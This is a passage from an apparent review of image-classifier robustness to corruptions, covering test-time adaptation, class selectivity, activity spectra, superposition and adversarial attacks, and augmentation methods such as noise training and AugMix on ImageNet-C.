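Averaged over all 15 corruptions, Tent raised CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy only slightly, from 61.2% to 62.0%, because large losses on some corruptions nearly cancelled large gains on others. CAMA raised it to 79.5%. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, CAMA's improvement was smaller, from 24.5% to 34.9%. CAMA assumes that each batch contains a representative mix of classes, and it needs a memory of earlier images when similar ones arrive together.

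CAMA changes only the scales and offsets of the normalization layers, so its gains imply that CLIP's other weights could already extract much more from the corrupted images. These gains also limit what one can infer from the Instagram-trained networks. Re-estimating their means and variances did not help, but a different adjustment might still have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### Early layers during training

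Adaptation shows that a network can make better use of corrupted images, but not where in the network the problem begins. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of linear probes on clean and corrupted images at several depths of ResNet-50. AugMix, Mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) and a modern training recipe all clearly narrowed the gap at layers 40 and 49, but at layers 1 and 10 it was almost the same as in an ordinary network. These training methods seem to help later layers cope with disturbed input but do little to prevent the disturbance in earlier layers.

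Yang and colleagues also followed a ResNet-18 through training. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between images in one set of activations matches the pattern in another, with a score of 1 meaning the patterns are the same. In the first layer and the first block of layers, CKA between clean and corrupted images was highest early in training and then declined, more steeply for more severe corruptions. In deeper blocks, it fluctuated without a clear trend. The estimated information shared between clean and corrupted activations also fell in the early layers and stayed roughly level in the deepest block.

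A layer's activations can stay similar under corruption without being useful for classification. A layer that output only the image's average brightness would change very little under pixel noise, but it could not distinguish dogs from cats. CKA is also unchanged when all the activations are rotated together, although such a rotation could make a fixed readout give wrong answers. The evidence from the decline in CKA therefore needs support from experiments that change the early layers and measure accuracy.

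Yang and colleagues tested two changes to how ResNet-50 is trained. Freezing the early layers partway through training raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Returning those layers to an earlier state and then training them very slowly raised it to 43.1%. Their explanation is that training first produces robust early features and later destroys them.

One of their checks makes this doubtful. They froze a ResNet-18's early layers at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and freezing earlier helped slightly more. At epoch 0 the weights are still random, so there are no learned features to protect. A simpler explanation is that long training on clean images fits the early layers too closely to the detail in those images, and that almost anything that limits this helps a little.

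### Refitting the probe

A probe fitted on clean activations can fail on corrupted ones for the same reason as the original readout. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted probes on clean activations and on corrupted ones. Their networks had 64 artificial neurons, each with a branching tree of inputs modelled on the dendrites of biological neurons. They trained the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, froze them, and then either added pixel noise to the images or multiplied each whole image by a random factor between 1/20 and 20.

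One linear probe was trained on clean images and another on images with the test corruption. The second probe classified the corrupted images more accurately. Some of the networks' errors therefore came from a readout that no longer matched the activations, as in the example where fog added 3 to every value. The result shows that some class information survived the corruption, but not that all of it did.

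In one comparison between versions of the same networks, accuracy did reflect how much class information the activations retained. Inhibitory inputs divided a neuron's response in one version and were subtracted from it in the other. The dividing version kept more of its accuracy under strong noise, and the subtracting version kept more when images became much brighter or darker. Safaai and colleagues estimated the retained information and found the same ordering. Comparing accuracy was therefore enough to rank the two versions, although the drop in accuracy exaggerated how much information each had lost.

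These networks are far smaller than a ResNet-50, and neither noise nor rescaling resembles blur or JPEG compression, so the result may not hold on ImageNet-C. The experiment is still a good template for a similar test there.

### Severe corruptions and destroyed information

If a corruption removes the object from the picture, we can't learn anything about the network's representation from an error. Some of ImageNet-C's settings do remove information. The strongest contrast corruption squeezes the usual 256 levels of brightness per colour into about 13, and fainter differences vanish when the program rounds the values. The strongest pixelation reduces the number of pixels to one sixteenth.

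Recognising an object may not require the missing detail, though, and we can check this by adapting the network. Any accuracy it recovers on the same corrupted images must come from information still in them. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested one network on every corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C.

| Severity | Accuracy without adaptation (%) | With re-estimated statistics (%) | With Tent (%) |
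|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Without adaptation, accuracy fell by 30 points from severity 1 to severity 5. With re-estimated statistics, it fell by only 11 points, so nearly two-thirds of the original decline cannot have come from destroyed information. On the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, re-estimation raised accuracy from 27% to 64%, and Tent raised it to 67%.

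The gains were largest for noise, at 26 points on average with re-estimation, and smallest for weather, at about 5. Each method also lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, by at most 1.1 points for Tent. These conditions were all mild, such as slight changes in brightness. The network was already at least 90% accurate on them, and replacing good statistics with estimates from 200 images could only add error.

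CIFAR-10-C is milder than ImageNet-C, so the objection is stronger for full-size images. Even there, adaptation raised the accuracy of the group-normalized ResNet-50 in *Adapt in the Wild* from 30.6% to 50.7% at severity 5, so at least 20 points of its error were avoidable. The remaining errors could reflect missing information or a network that still handles the images badly, and adaptation alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

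Training a network directly on a corruption gives another lower bound on how much information the corrupted images still contain. Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on a kind of noise recognised most images with that noise, so those images still contained enough information to be recognised, even though networks without that training failed on the same noise.

### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

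Relative mCE corrects for clean accuracy by subtracting the clean error. Safaai and colleagues use a ratio instead, the share of above-chance accuracy that a network keeps:

R = (corrupted accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% keeps 56% of its accuracy but only half of its above-chance accuracy. With 1,000 classes, subtracting chance accuracy hardly changes the result.

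No formula completely removes the influence of clean accuracy, because a network with higher clean accuracy may also have larger margins, which protect its answers from the same displacement. Comparing pairs of networks with nearly equal clean accuracy is safer. Yang and colleagues provide such pairs on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. In the table, "reset" means returning the early layers to an earlier state during training.

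| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary (%) | Clean accuracy, reset (%) | mCE, ordinary | mCE, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 71.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 95.8 | 93.4 |
| MobileViT-S | 85.4 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 87.0 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 |
| MambaOut-femto | 94.1 | 93.1 | 60.0 | 58.5 |

Clean accuracy changed by at most one point in every pair, while mCE improved by 16.5 points for Wide ResNet-50 and by 0.9 to 2.4 points for the others. Clean accuracy therefore does not determine a network's corruption score, although the difference was small in most of these pairs.

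Re-estimating batch-normalization statistics gives the most controlled comparison because it involves a single trained network. It lowers ResNet-50's mCE on corrupted images from 76.7 to 62.2 without changing the learned weights or the 76.1% accuracy on clean images. The 14.5-point difference therefore comes entirely from how the network normalizes its activations.

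## Whether spreading information over more units helps

Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that redundancy makes large networks more robust, but they did not vary redundancy separately from network design. Other researchers have since trained networks that share a design but represent information differently, and compared how well they withstand altered images.

### Five properties of a code

A code can be "distributed" in several senses, and experiments on one of them do not settle the others.

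| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Class selectivity | How much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to the rest |
| Sparseness | The fraction of units that are active for one image |
| Dimensionality | The number of directions in which the activation vectors vary appreciably |
| Redundancy | How much of the information survives when some units fail |
| Superposition | The coding of more features than the layer has dimensions |

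Redundancy, class selectivity, dimensionality, superposition and sparsity can change separately. Suppose a layer has ten units, each of which responds to one of ten classes. Adding nine copies of every unit makes the code far more redundant but leaves class selectivity and dimensionality the same. Rotating all the activation vectors together makes each unit respond to a mixture of classes, which lowers selectivity without changing dimensionality or superposition. A unit that is active for one image in twenty, regardless of class, is sparse in its activity but has no class selectivity.

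### A penalty on class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, changed selectivity during training and measured the effect on corrupted images. Morcos had earlier run the unit-deletion experiments on CIFAR-10. For each feature map, they averaged the activation over all positions and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

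where μ_max is the mean activation for the class that drives the unit most strongly and μ_rest is the mean for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1, as in a local code.

A unit with low selectivity can carry more information about the class than a unit with high selectivity. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is fully on for five and off for the other five has a selectivity of only 0.38 but conveys one bit about the class, while a unit that is on for just one class has a selectivity of 1 and conveys less than half a bit. Lowering selectivity can therefore mean that each unit helps represent more classes, which is close to the 1986 definition of a distributed code.

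To control selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity)

They averaged selectivity over the units in each layer and then across layers, excluding the readout, which has to be selective. With α = −2, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the loss, and a mean of 0.2 adds 0.4. Training therefore lowers selectivity when α is negative and raises it when α is positive.

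They considered three hypotheses. Higher selectivity might help by concentrating class information in few units, which would leave a corruption fewer important directions to damage. Lower selectivity might instead help by spreading the information, which would dilute the damage. Or the penalty might make no difference, if it changed the code only in directions that corruptions do not affect.

### Effects on corrupted images

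The workshop paper used a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet and a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a ResNet-50 and reported fuller results in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. They trained 20 copies of each smaller network at every value of α and five copies of the ResNet-50.

Lowering selectivity raised ResNet-18's average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C, over all corruptions and severities, from 13.5% without the penalty to 17.0% at α = −2. The network classified roughly a quarter more images correctly but still got 83% wrong. The workshop paper puts the largest gain at about 4 points. Both accuracy scores may be too low, because Tiny ImageNet-C contains different photographs from Tiny ImageNet's own test set, and these may differ from the training images even before corruption.

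Accuracy improved on most corruption types. The longer paper reports gains on all 15 corruptions for ResNet-18, on 14 of 15 for ResNet-50, and on 14 of the 19 in CIFAR-10-C, which include the four extra corruptions meant for development. The workshop paper reports gains on all 19, so the details of the CIFAR-10 result are less certain.

Lowering selectivity can also raise accuracy on clean images, which alone would raise accuracy on corrupted ones. Leavitt and Morcos therefore divided corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy. In their workshop paper, they report that this ratio improved on 12 of 15 corruptions for ResNet-18 and 15 of 19 for the CIFAR-10 network. This suggests that higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement, but the penalty may have widened the margins between classes rather than made the representations more stable under corruption.

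As selectivity rose, ResNet-18's corrupted accuracy stayed about level until α reached 1 and then fell, so raising selectivity did not simply reverse the effect. The CIFAR-10 network lost much more accuracy. At very high selectivity, ResNet-18's ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy seemed to improve, but by then its clean accuracy had dropped towards chance and could fall little further.

Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether making a network more robust changes its selectivity. Training with AugMix, which improves robustness to corruption, lowered mean selectivity, and they concluded that robustness and selectivity each affect the other. The experiment does not establish this, because AugMix's varied training images could have improved robustness and lowered selectivity independently. The drop in selectivity was also small, similar to that from a penalty of α = −0.1 or −0.2, so selectivity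 probably accounts for little of AugMix's benefit.

The penalty made no difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify. Leavitt and Morcos shrank the photographs to 64 pixels and used the 74 classes that ImageNet-A shares with Tiny ImageNet.

### The cost against adversarial perturbations

Lowering selectivity also made networks less accurate under strong attacks. Leavitt and Morcos tested two attacks that compute how the loss depends on each pixel. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by one fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit.

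A network can appear robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for constructing attacks. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos computed attacks on networks trained without the penalty and tested the other networks on the same images. The highly selective networks still did better under strong attacks, so misleading gradients do not explain the whole difference. Training on PGD images also raised selectivity, once they excluded units that had stopped responding to any input.

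They traced the vulnerability to the *Jacobian*, the table of rates at which each output changes with each pixel. When its entries are large, a tiny change to the image can change the outputs a lot. Networks with low selectivity had larger Jacobians, so an attacker could change their outputs more with a perturbation of the same size.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results on common corruptions. For faint enough independent noise with standard deviation σ, the typical change in the outputs is σ times the overall size of the Jacobian. A network with a larger Jacobian should therefore react more to faint noise as well, yet lower selectivity improved ResNet-18's accuracy on all three noise corruptions. One possible reason is that the Jacobian describes very small changes, whereas ImageNet-style corruptions are large. Another is that the Jacobian's size depends on the scale of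 the outputs, so doubling every class score doubles the Jacobian and every margin without changing any answer. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that the networks most robust to corruption are, on average, the more easily perturbed ones.

They also compared how strongly each unit responded to small changes in different images. This sensitivity varied widely from image to image in selective units, and varied less in the units of less selective networks. An attacker can therefore rely on more units responding in a less selective network. The measurements do not explain why more uniform sensitivity would help against fog or blur.

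### Dimensionality and dilution

Leavitt and Morcos measured dimensionality with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They counted the directions needed to account for most of the variance (90% in one paper, 95% in the other) and divided that count by the total number of dimensions to get a score. If 50 directions are needed to account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 200 units, the score is 0.25.

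Lower selectivity was associated with higher dimensionality in roughly the first nine layers of ResNet-18 and in every layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Corruption also changed the activations in more directions in less selective networks, as measured by the dimensionality of the differences between activations for clean and altered images. Adversarial perturbations raised the dimensionality of the early layers much further.

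Dilution can be described geometrically. With the same displacement of 5 and margin of 2, if the displacement is spread evenly over four directions, one of which leads toward another class, the component in that direction is 5/√4, or 2.5. This exceeds the margin, so the network misclassifies the input. Over 100 directions, the component is 0.5 and the classification doesn't change. But an attacker can choose the most damaging combination of directions instead of an even spread, and has more combinations to choose from when more directions are sensitive.

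The account fits the results, but an important part of it is untested. Leavitt and Morcos infer from the large dimensionality of adversarial changes that these changes fall on the directions that affect the class scores, without measuring the overlap. The number of directions alone does not show whether they affect the scores.

The less selective networks were more robust, and their early layers varied in more directions. The gain in robustness therefore does not look like the redundancy that Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed. If the penalty had made units copy one another, dimensionality would have stayed the same or fallen, since a copy adds no new direction. The penalty must also have done more than rotate the code, because a rotation would have left dimensionality unchanged.

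Leavitt and Morcos varied selectivity in small convolutional networks, using one kind of penalty and datasets with at most 200 classes. They describe applying the penalty to many classes as an open problem and warn that the findings may not extend to other models or tasks. Within those limits, the experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of different network designs, because the networks in each group had the same units and training images.

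### The spectrum of activity in mouse visual cortex

A single dimensionality score does not show how the variance is distributed among directions. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stringer and colleagues measured this distribution in the visual cortex of mice. Stringer's team recorded about 10,000 neurons while the mice looked at large sets of pictures, including 2,800 from ImageNet.

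Principal component analysis gives the *spectrum* of the activity, which is the list of variances along each direction, from largest to smallest. In the mice, the variance of the n-th direction was roughly proportional to n^(−α), with α close to 1 for natural images, so the tenth direction had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth.

| Exponent α | Variance of the 100th direction (first = 1) | Directions needed for 90% of the variance |
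|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 900 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 473 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 6 |

A code with an exponent of 2 hardly uses most of its directions. If the exponent is near 0, the code uses all of them equally, but this gives the highest-numbered directions, which respond to fine differences between images, as much influence as the ones that respond to coarse differences.

Stringer and colleagues proved a limit on how slowly the variance can fall in a smooth code, one in which a slight change to the image changes the activity only slightly. If images vary in d dimensions and the number of neurons grows without bound, the variance of the nth principal component must fall faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)). The limiting exponent is 2 when d is 2 and 1.02 when d is 100, so for complex images the mouse's exponent is close to the lowest that smoothness allows. They conjectured that a code near this limit balances detail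 against robustness.

### Imposing the spectrum on artificial networks

Nassar and colleagues tested the conjecture on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They penalised each layer whose spectrum differed from 1/n, starting with the tenth direction because the mouse data followed the rule only from about there. If λ is the measured variance of a direction and γ is its target, the penalty for that direction is proportional to

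(λ/γ − 1)² + max(0, λ/γ − 1)

A variance 20% below the target adds 0.04 to the penalty, while one 20% above it adds 0.24, so the penalty is much larger for a spectrum that falls too slowly.

A network with a single hidden layer of 2,000 units became significantly more robust to both adversarial methods without training on any adversarial images. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, penalising all three layers improved robustness, but penalising only the last did not. In a small convolutional network, penalising the last hidden layer was enough to improve it.

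They also *whitened* the second hidden layer of these deeper networks, rescaling its activity so that every direction had the same variance. This made the fully connected network more vulnerable because whitening amplifies disturbances in low-variance directions. For example, it multiplies everything in a direction with a variance of 0.01 by ten. A 1/n spectrum in the next layer did not reverse this effect.

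Dimensionality alone cannot predict adversarial robustness. Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with higher-dimensional codes were easier to attack. In Nassar and colleagues' single-layer experiment, however, the penalised network used more directions than the ordinary one and was harder to attack, while the whitened layer used as many directions as possible and was fragile. The shape of the spectrum, the layer and the task also matter.

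A 1/n spectrum is not necessary either. Directly penalising the sensitivity of the loss to the pixels protected the deeper networks better against attacks, even though their spectra did not follow 1/n.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns adversarial perturbations. The only test close to a common corruption added white noise to the digits. In that test, the gap between the two penalties narrowed, and the spectrum penalty performed better in the convolutional network. Nassar and colleagues did not test blur, weather or compression, and they used three random starts for each result. The experiment gives little reason to expect that a mouse-like spectrum would improve an ImageNet-C score.

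### Redundancy as error correction

Engineers protect messages with forms of redundancy that are more efficient than copying. Copying two numbers, a and b, so that both survive the loss of any one unit takes four units. Three units are enough if they store a, b and a + b, because any two of these values determine the third.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply this reasoning to dropout. If a code has no redundancy and each of N layers loses a fraction D of its units, the remaining capacity is

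C · (1 − D)^N

where C is the capacity without losses. If the network repairs the damage at each layer, it can carry

C · (1 − D)

through all of them. With 20% dropout in five layers, these come to 33% and 80% of C. The cost is that the network has to give up some capacity from the start to make room for the repair.

Redundancy should also be visible in the spectrum. The three-unit code varies in only two directions, since its third unit depends on the others. In general, a highly redundant code uses few of its possible directions, so its spectrum falls steeply. Marshall and Kirchner measured the spectrum in a ResNet trained to compress and reconstruct images. It fell at about the 1/n rate in the early layers, more slowly in the middle layers and faster in the final ones, which suggests that the middle layers are the least redundant.

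Marshall and Kirchner found that networks trained with more dropout had steeper spectra. In later layers, the spectra also had a step, with many directions in use and then a sudden drop, as an error-correcting code would produce. They did not identify the code, and they tested the effect of losing units rather than corrupting images.

The three-unit example shows why protection against lost units may not extend to fog. If one unit reads zero, its value no longer matches the other two, and a decoder that knows which unit failed can restore it. If fog halves the activity of all three, they hold a/2, b/2 and (a + b)/2. The third value is still the sum of the first two, so no check within this code can detect the error. The averaging calculation has the same weakness with errors common to all units.

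In coding theory, redundancy is also distinct from variation in more directions, though "spreading information" can mean either. Marshall and Kirchner associate protection with redundancy and a steep spectrum, whereas Leavitt and Morcos obtained better corruption scores from networks whose early layers varied in more directions. Both could be right, since lost units and corrupted images damage a code in different ways, but the two results can't both be cited as evidence that redundancy helps against corruption.

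### Three features in two dimensions

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose a layer with two units represents fur, wheels and leaves as three arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart. The activation vector is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of this vector and the feature's arrow. The dot product of two arrows 120 degrees apart is −0.5, so each feature that is present lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength.

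| Features present | Fur | Wheels | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fur and wheels | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fur, wheels and leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, a threshold at zero removes the negative readings, leaving the exact answer. With two features, each reads at half strength. With three, the arrows cancel and the layer loses all the information. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse (few are present at once).

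Interference also gives an attacker more to work with. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths of fur, wheels and leaves, the reading for fur is

a₁ − (a₂ + a₃)/2

An attacker can lower the fur reading by weakening the fur slightly and adding faint traces of wheels and leaves. If the combined size of the three changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) is limited to ε, the best combination moves the reading by √1.5·ε, or about 1.22ε, compared with ε if fur had its own dimension. With k features spread evenly through n dimensions, the factor is √(k/n), which is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

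The same formula applies to random noise. If every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the reading for fur has a standard deviation of 1.22σ. Superposition would make the layer more sensitive to noise by the same factor. With 100 features, an attack moves a reading about ten times as far as noise of the same total length, because all parts of the attack push the reading in the same direction. These figures leave out the threshold, which removes some small interference.

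### Superposition and adversarial vulnerability

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that such interference is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them, following a design Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. They varied how often the features appeared. Making features rarer led the networks to represent more of them in the same 20 units.

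Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so that each feature interfered with only one other. New networks that Gorton and Lewis trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs represented fewer features per dimension and had about half as much interference on average. Some were also more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

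Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each image. They applied them to existing ResNet-18s that had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. The stronger the attacks used in training, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations. They took this as a sign of less superposition, because overlapping features are harder to separate.

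Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of ResNet-18, PGD raised the average number from 126 to 351, while the single-step method raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their evidence for real networks is indirect, because they could change robustness and look for an effect on superposition, but not the reverse. They could not think of another reason why the autoencoders would do better, but lower dimensionality is one candidate. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier findings that adversarial training reduces the number of directions a representation uses, and activations confined to fewer directions may be easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap.

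Gorton and Lewis did not test common corruptions. The noise calculation suggests that less superposition should also help with noise, but a corruption such as fog weakens many features together, and the theory makes no clear prediction for that case.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training can increase superposition. This is evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability, because if it did, adversarial training should always reduce superposition.

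They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. Let p_i be the share of the autoencoder's total activation that belongs to feature i. The number of *effective features* is

F = e^H

where H is the entropy of these shares.

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, F, by the number of units gives the measure of superposition. In a two-unit layer, these examples would score 2 and 1.3. A score above 1 means that features must share dimensions.

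Bereska and colleagues applied PGD training to networks of many widths on tasks of varying difficulty. On images of digits and clothing, networks that distinguished only two classes gained features, up to twice the original number. With ten classes, the number fell by as much as 60%. The result also depended on width, with 8-unit single-layer networks losing features on every task and 512-unit ones gaining them even with ten classes. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many.

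They interpret this to mean that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it withstand attacks, while a network that already needs all its capacity has to drop some features. This would also explain Gorton and Lewis's result, since telling 1,000 ImageNet classes apart is demanding for a ResNet-18. However, the two studies use their autoencoders to measure different things, so their results agree only loosely.

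The finding rules out the claim that networks become adversarially robust only by using fewer features. It leaves open whether superposition does harm, because adversarial training changes many things at once, and some of those changes could outweigh any harm from interference. The number of effective features can also rise without an increase in superposition in the strict sense. If a layer of 512 units went from 50 effective features to 100, each feature could still have its own dimension.

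Another experiment by Bereska and colleagues supports the coding-theory account of dropout. They trained networks on a set of logic puzzles with increasing dropout, and the number of effective features fell by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. The researchers suggest that each feature needs several units to survive dropout, which leaves less room for other features. Redundancy and superposition thus compete for the same units, although both make a single unit take part in several features.

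### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes an explanation for the cases in which superposition falls. The explanation distinguishes robust features from *non-robust* ones, which help predict the label on clean images but which a small perturbation can overturn. If adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, the network has fewer features to represent, so superposition falls.

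Elimadi used the same toy networks, with 100 features and 20 units. In one experiment, 30 features had values up to 6, to represent robust features, and the other 70 had values up to 0.2, to represent non-robust ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary networks kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

The result is clear-cut partly because of how the experiment defines the two groups. The attack's length was 10% of the average input's, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 depending on sparsity. That is several times the largest value a weak feature could have, so the attacker could erase or fake any weak feature, and a network would gain almost nothing by representing them. Elimadi also limited the study to sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, where adversarial training consistently makes networks drop more features. At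 0.7 and below, networks drop most features with or without it, and at 0.98 and above they keep all of them.

In photographs, features that are easy to attack are not always the ones that corruptions remove. Fog can preserve fine texture that an attacker could easily change, and erase broad patches of colour that are hard to attack. Dropping non-robust features could therefore make a network better or worse on common corruptions. The adversarially trained networks showed both effects, as their accuracy rose on noise and fell on fog.

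## Training methods that raise corruption scores

Adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network classified 29.1% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On images with added fog, accuracy was 5.8% instead of 45.8%.

Most methods that raise the score use *data augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images but keeps their labels. The ImageNet-C rules discourage researchers from training on the test corruptions. But an alteration can closely resemble a test corruption without being identical to it, so a better score may only mean that the network was trained on similar corruptions.

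### Tuned noise training

The simplest method is to add Gaussian noise to the training images. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding noise with standard deviation σ to half the images in each batch and leaving the other half clean. They repeated this with several values of σ.

Training with Gaussian noise worked best at a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.5, which is stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38). The mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 77 to 64, while clean accuracy hardly changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Drawing σ at random from ImageNet-C's five noise levels gave 45.2% accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions, compared with 47.1% for the single value.

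Earlier attempts at noise training, which used different set-ups, had given little or no benefit on other corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues, whose networks failed to transfer from one type of noise to another, had used much heavier noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* had added noise to every image and trained a different network from scratch.

Part of the improvement comes from training on Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions. Accuracy rose by about 31 points on the three noise corruptions and by 4.8 points on the other twelve, so noise accounts for about three-fifths of the total gain. Much of the rest came from corruptions that damage fine detail. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. It fell slightly on fog and did not change on contrast.

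Training on speckle noise instead is allowed under the rule, because speckle is one of the four corruptions reserved for development. A network trained this way reached 46.4% on ImageNet-C and roughly doubled the ordinary network's accuracy on all three test noises, so training within the rule still prepared it for those noises.

### Noise that adapts to the network

Rusak and colleagues then replaced Gaussian noise with noise that a second, very small network learns to generate. Their method, adversarial noise training, has four steps:

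1. The generator turns random numbers into a noise value for each pixel, independently of the neighbouring pixels. The program scales the whole pattern to a fixed length, about that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5.
2. Training adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss, and adjusts the classifier to lower it.
3. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from saved earlier versions, so that the classifier does not forget them.
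4. Three times per pass through the training images, a new generator trained from scratch replaces the old one.

The generator controls only the distribution of the noise values, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image.

To see how much noise each network could tolerate, they increased the noise on each test image until the network made a mistake. The median length of the noise vector at that point was 39 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 75 after Gaussian noise training and 137 after adversarial noise training. The last network withstood almost twice as much Gaussian noise as the second, but its mCE was only two points better, at 62 against 64. Its accuracy on the twelve corruptions other than noise was only slightly higher, at 47.7% against 47.1%.

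A variant in which neighbouring pixels can share noise did slightly better on snow, which also forms small clumps.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues designed AugMix to expose a network to many mild alterations at once. It uses simple operations such as rotating, shifting, or reducing the number of colour levels. For each training image, the program runs a few short chains of randomly chosen operations and blends the results with each other and with the original:

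x_aug = m·x + (1 − m)·[w₁·c₁(x) + w₂·c₂(x) + w₃·c₃(x)]

Here x is the original image, c₁ to c₃ are the chains, w₁ to w₃ are random weights that sum to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending keeps the image recognisable even when one chain distorts it badly.

AugMix also changes the loss. The network classifies the original and two different mixtures of it, which gives three lists of class probabilities, p, p₁ and p₂. With M as their average, the loss is

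classification loss on p + λ·[KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)] / 3

KL(p‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_k·log(p_k / M_k), which is zero when the two lists are equal. The bracket divided by three is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and λ sets its weight. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for one mixture and 0.6 for the other. The average is 0.8 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.06, whereas it would be zero if all three probabilities were 0.9.

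This term rewards consistent predictions, which do not require a stable representation. A network can satisfy it either by keeping the activation vector still or by letting the vector move in directions that do not affect the class scores.

Rusak and colleagues tested the published AugMix network and their own on the same stored ImageNet-C files.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | All 15 corruptions (%) | Without the 3 noises (%) | mCE |
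|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 77 |
| Photographs and stylized images | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 69 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 65 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 64 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 62 |
| Adversarial noise (correlated) and stylized images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 | 61 |

Adversarial noise training beats AugMix by 2.8 points over all 15 corruptions but loses to it by 2.7 points over the 12 that are not noise. AugMix would therefore be the better choice for a camera that works in good light, despite its higher mCE.

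AugMix leaves out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness because they overlap with the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterize, an operation it keeps, still resembles JPEG compression, one of those corruptions, because reducing the number of colour levels produces similar flat patches.

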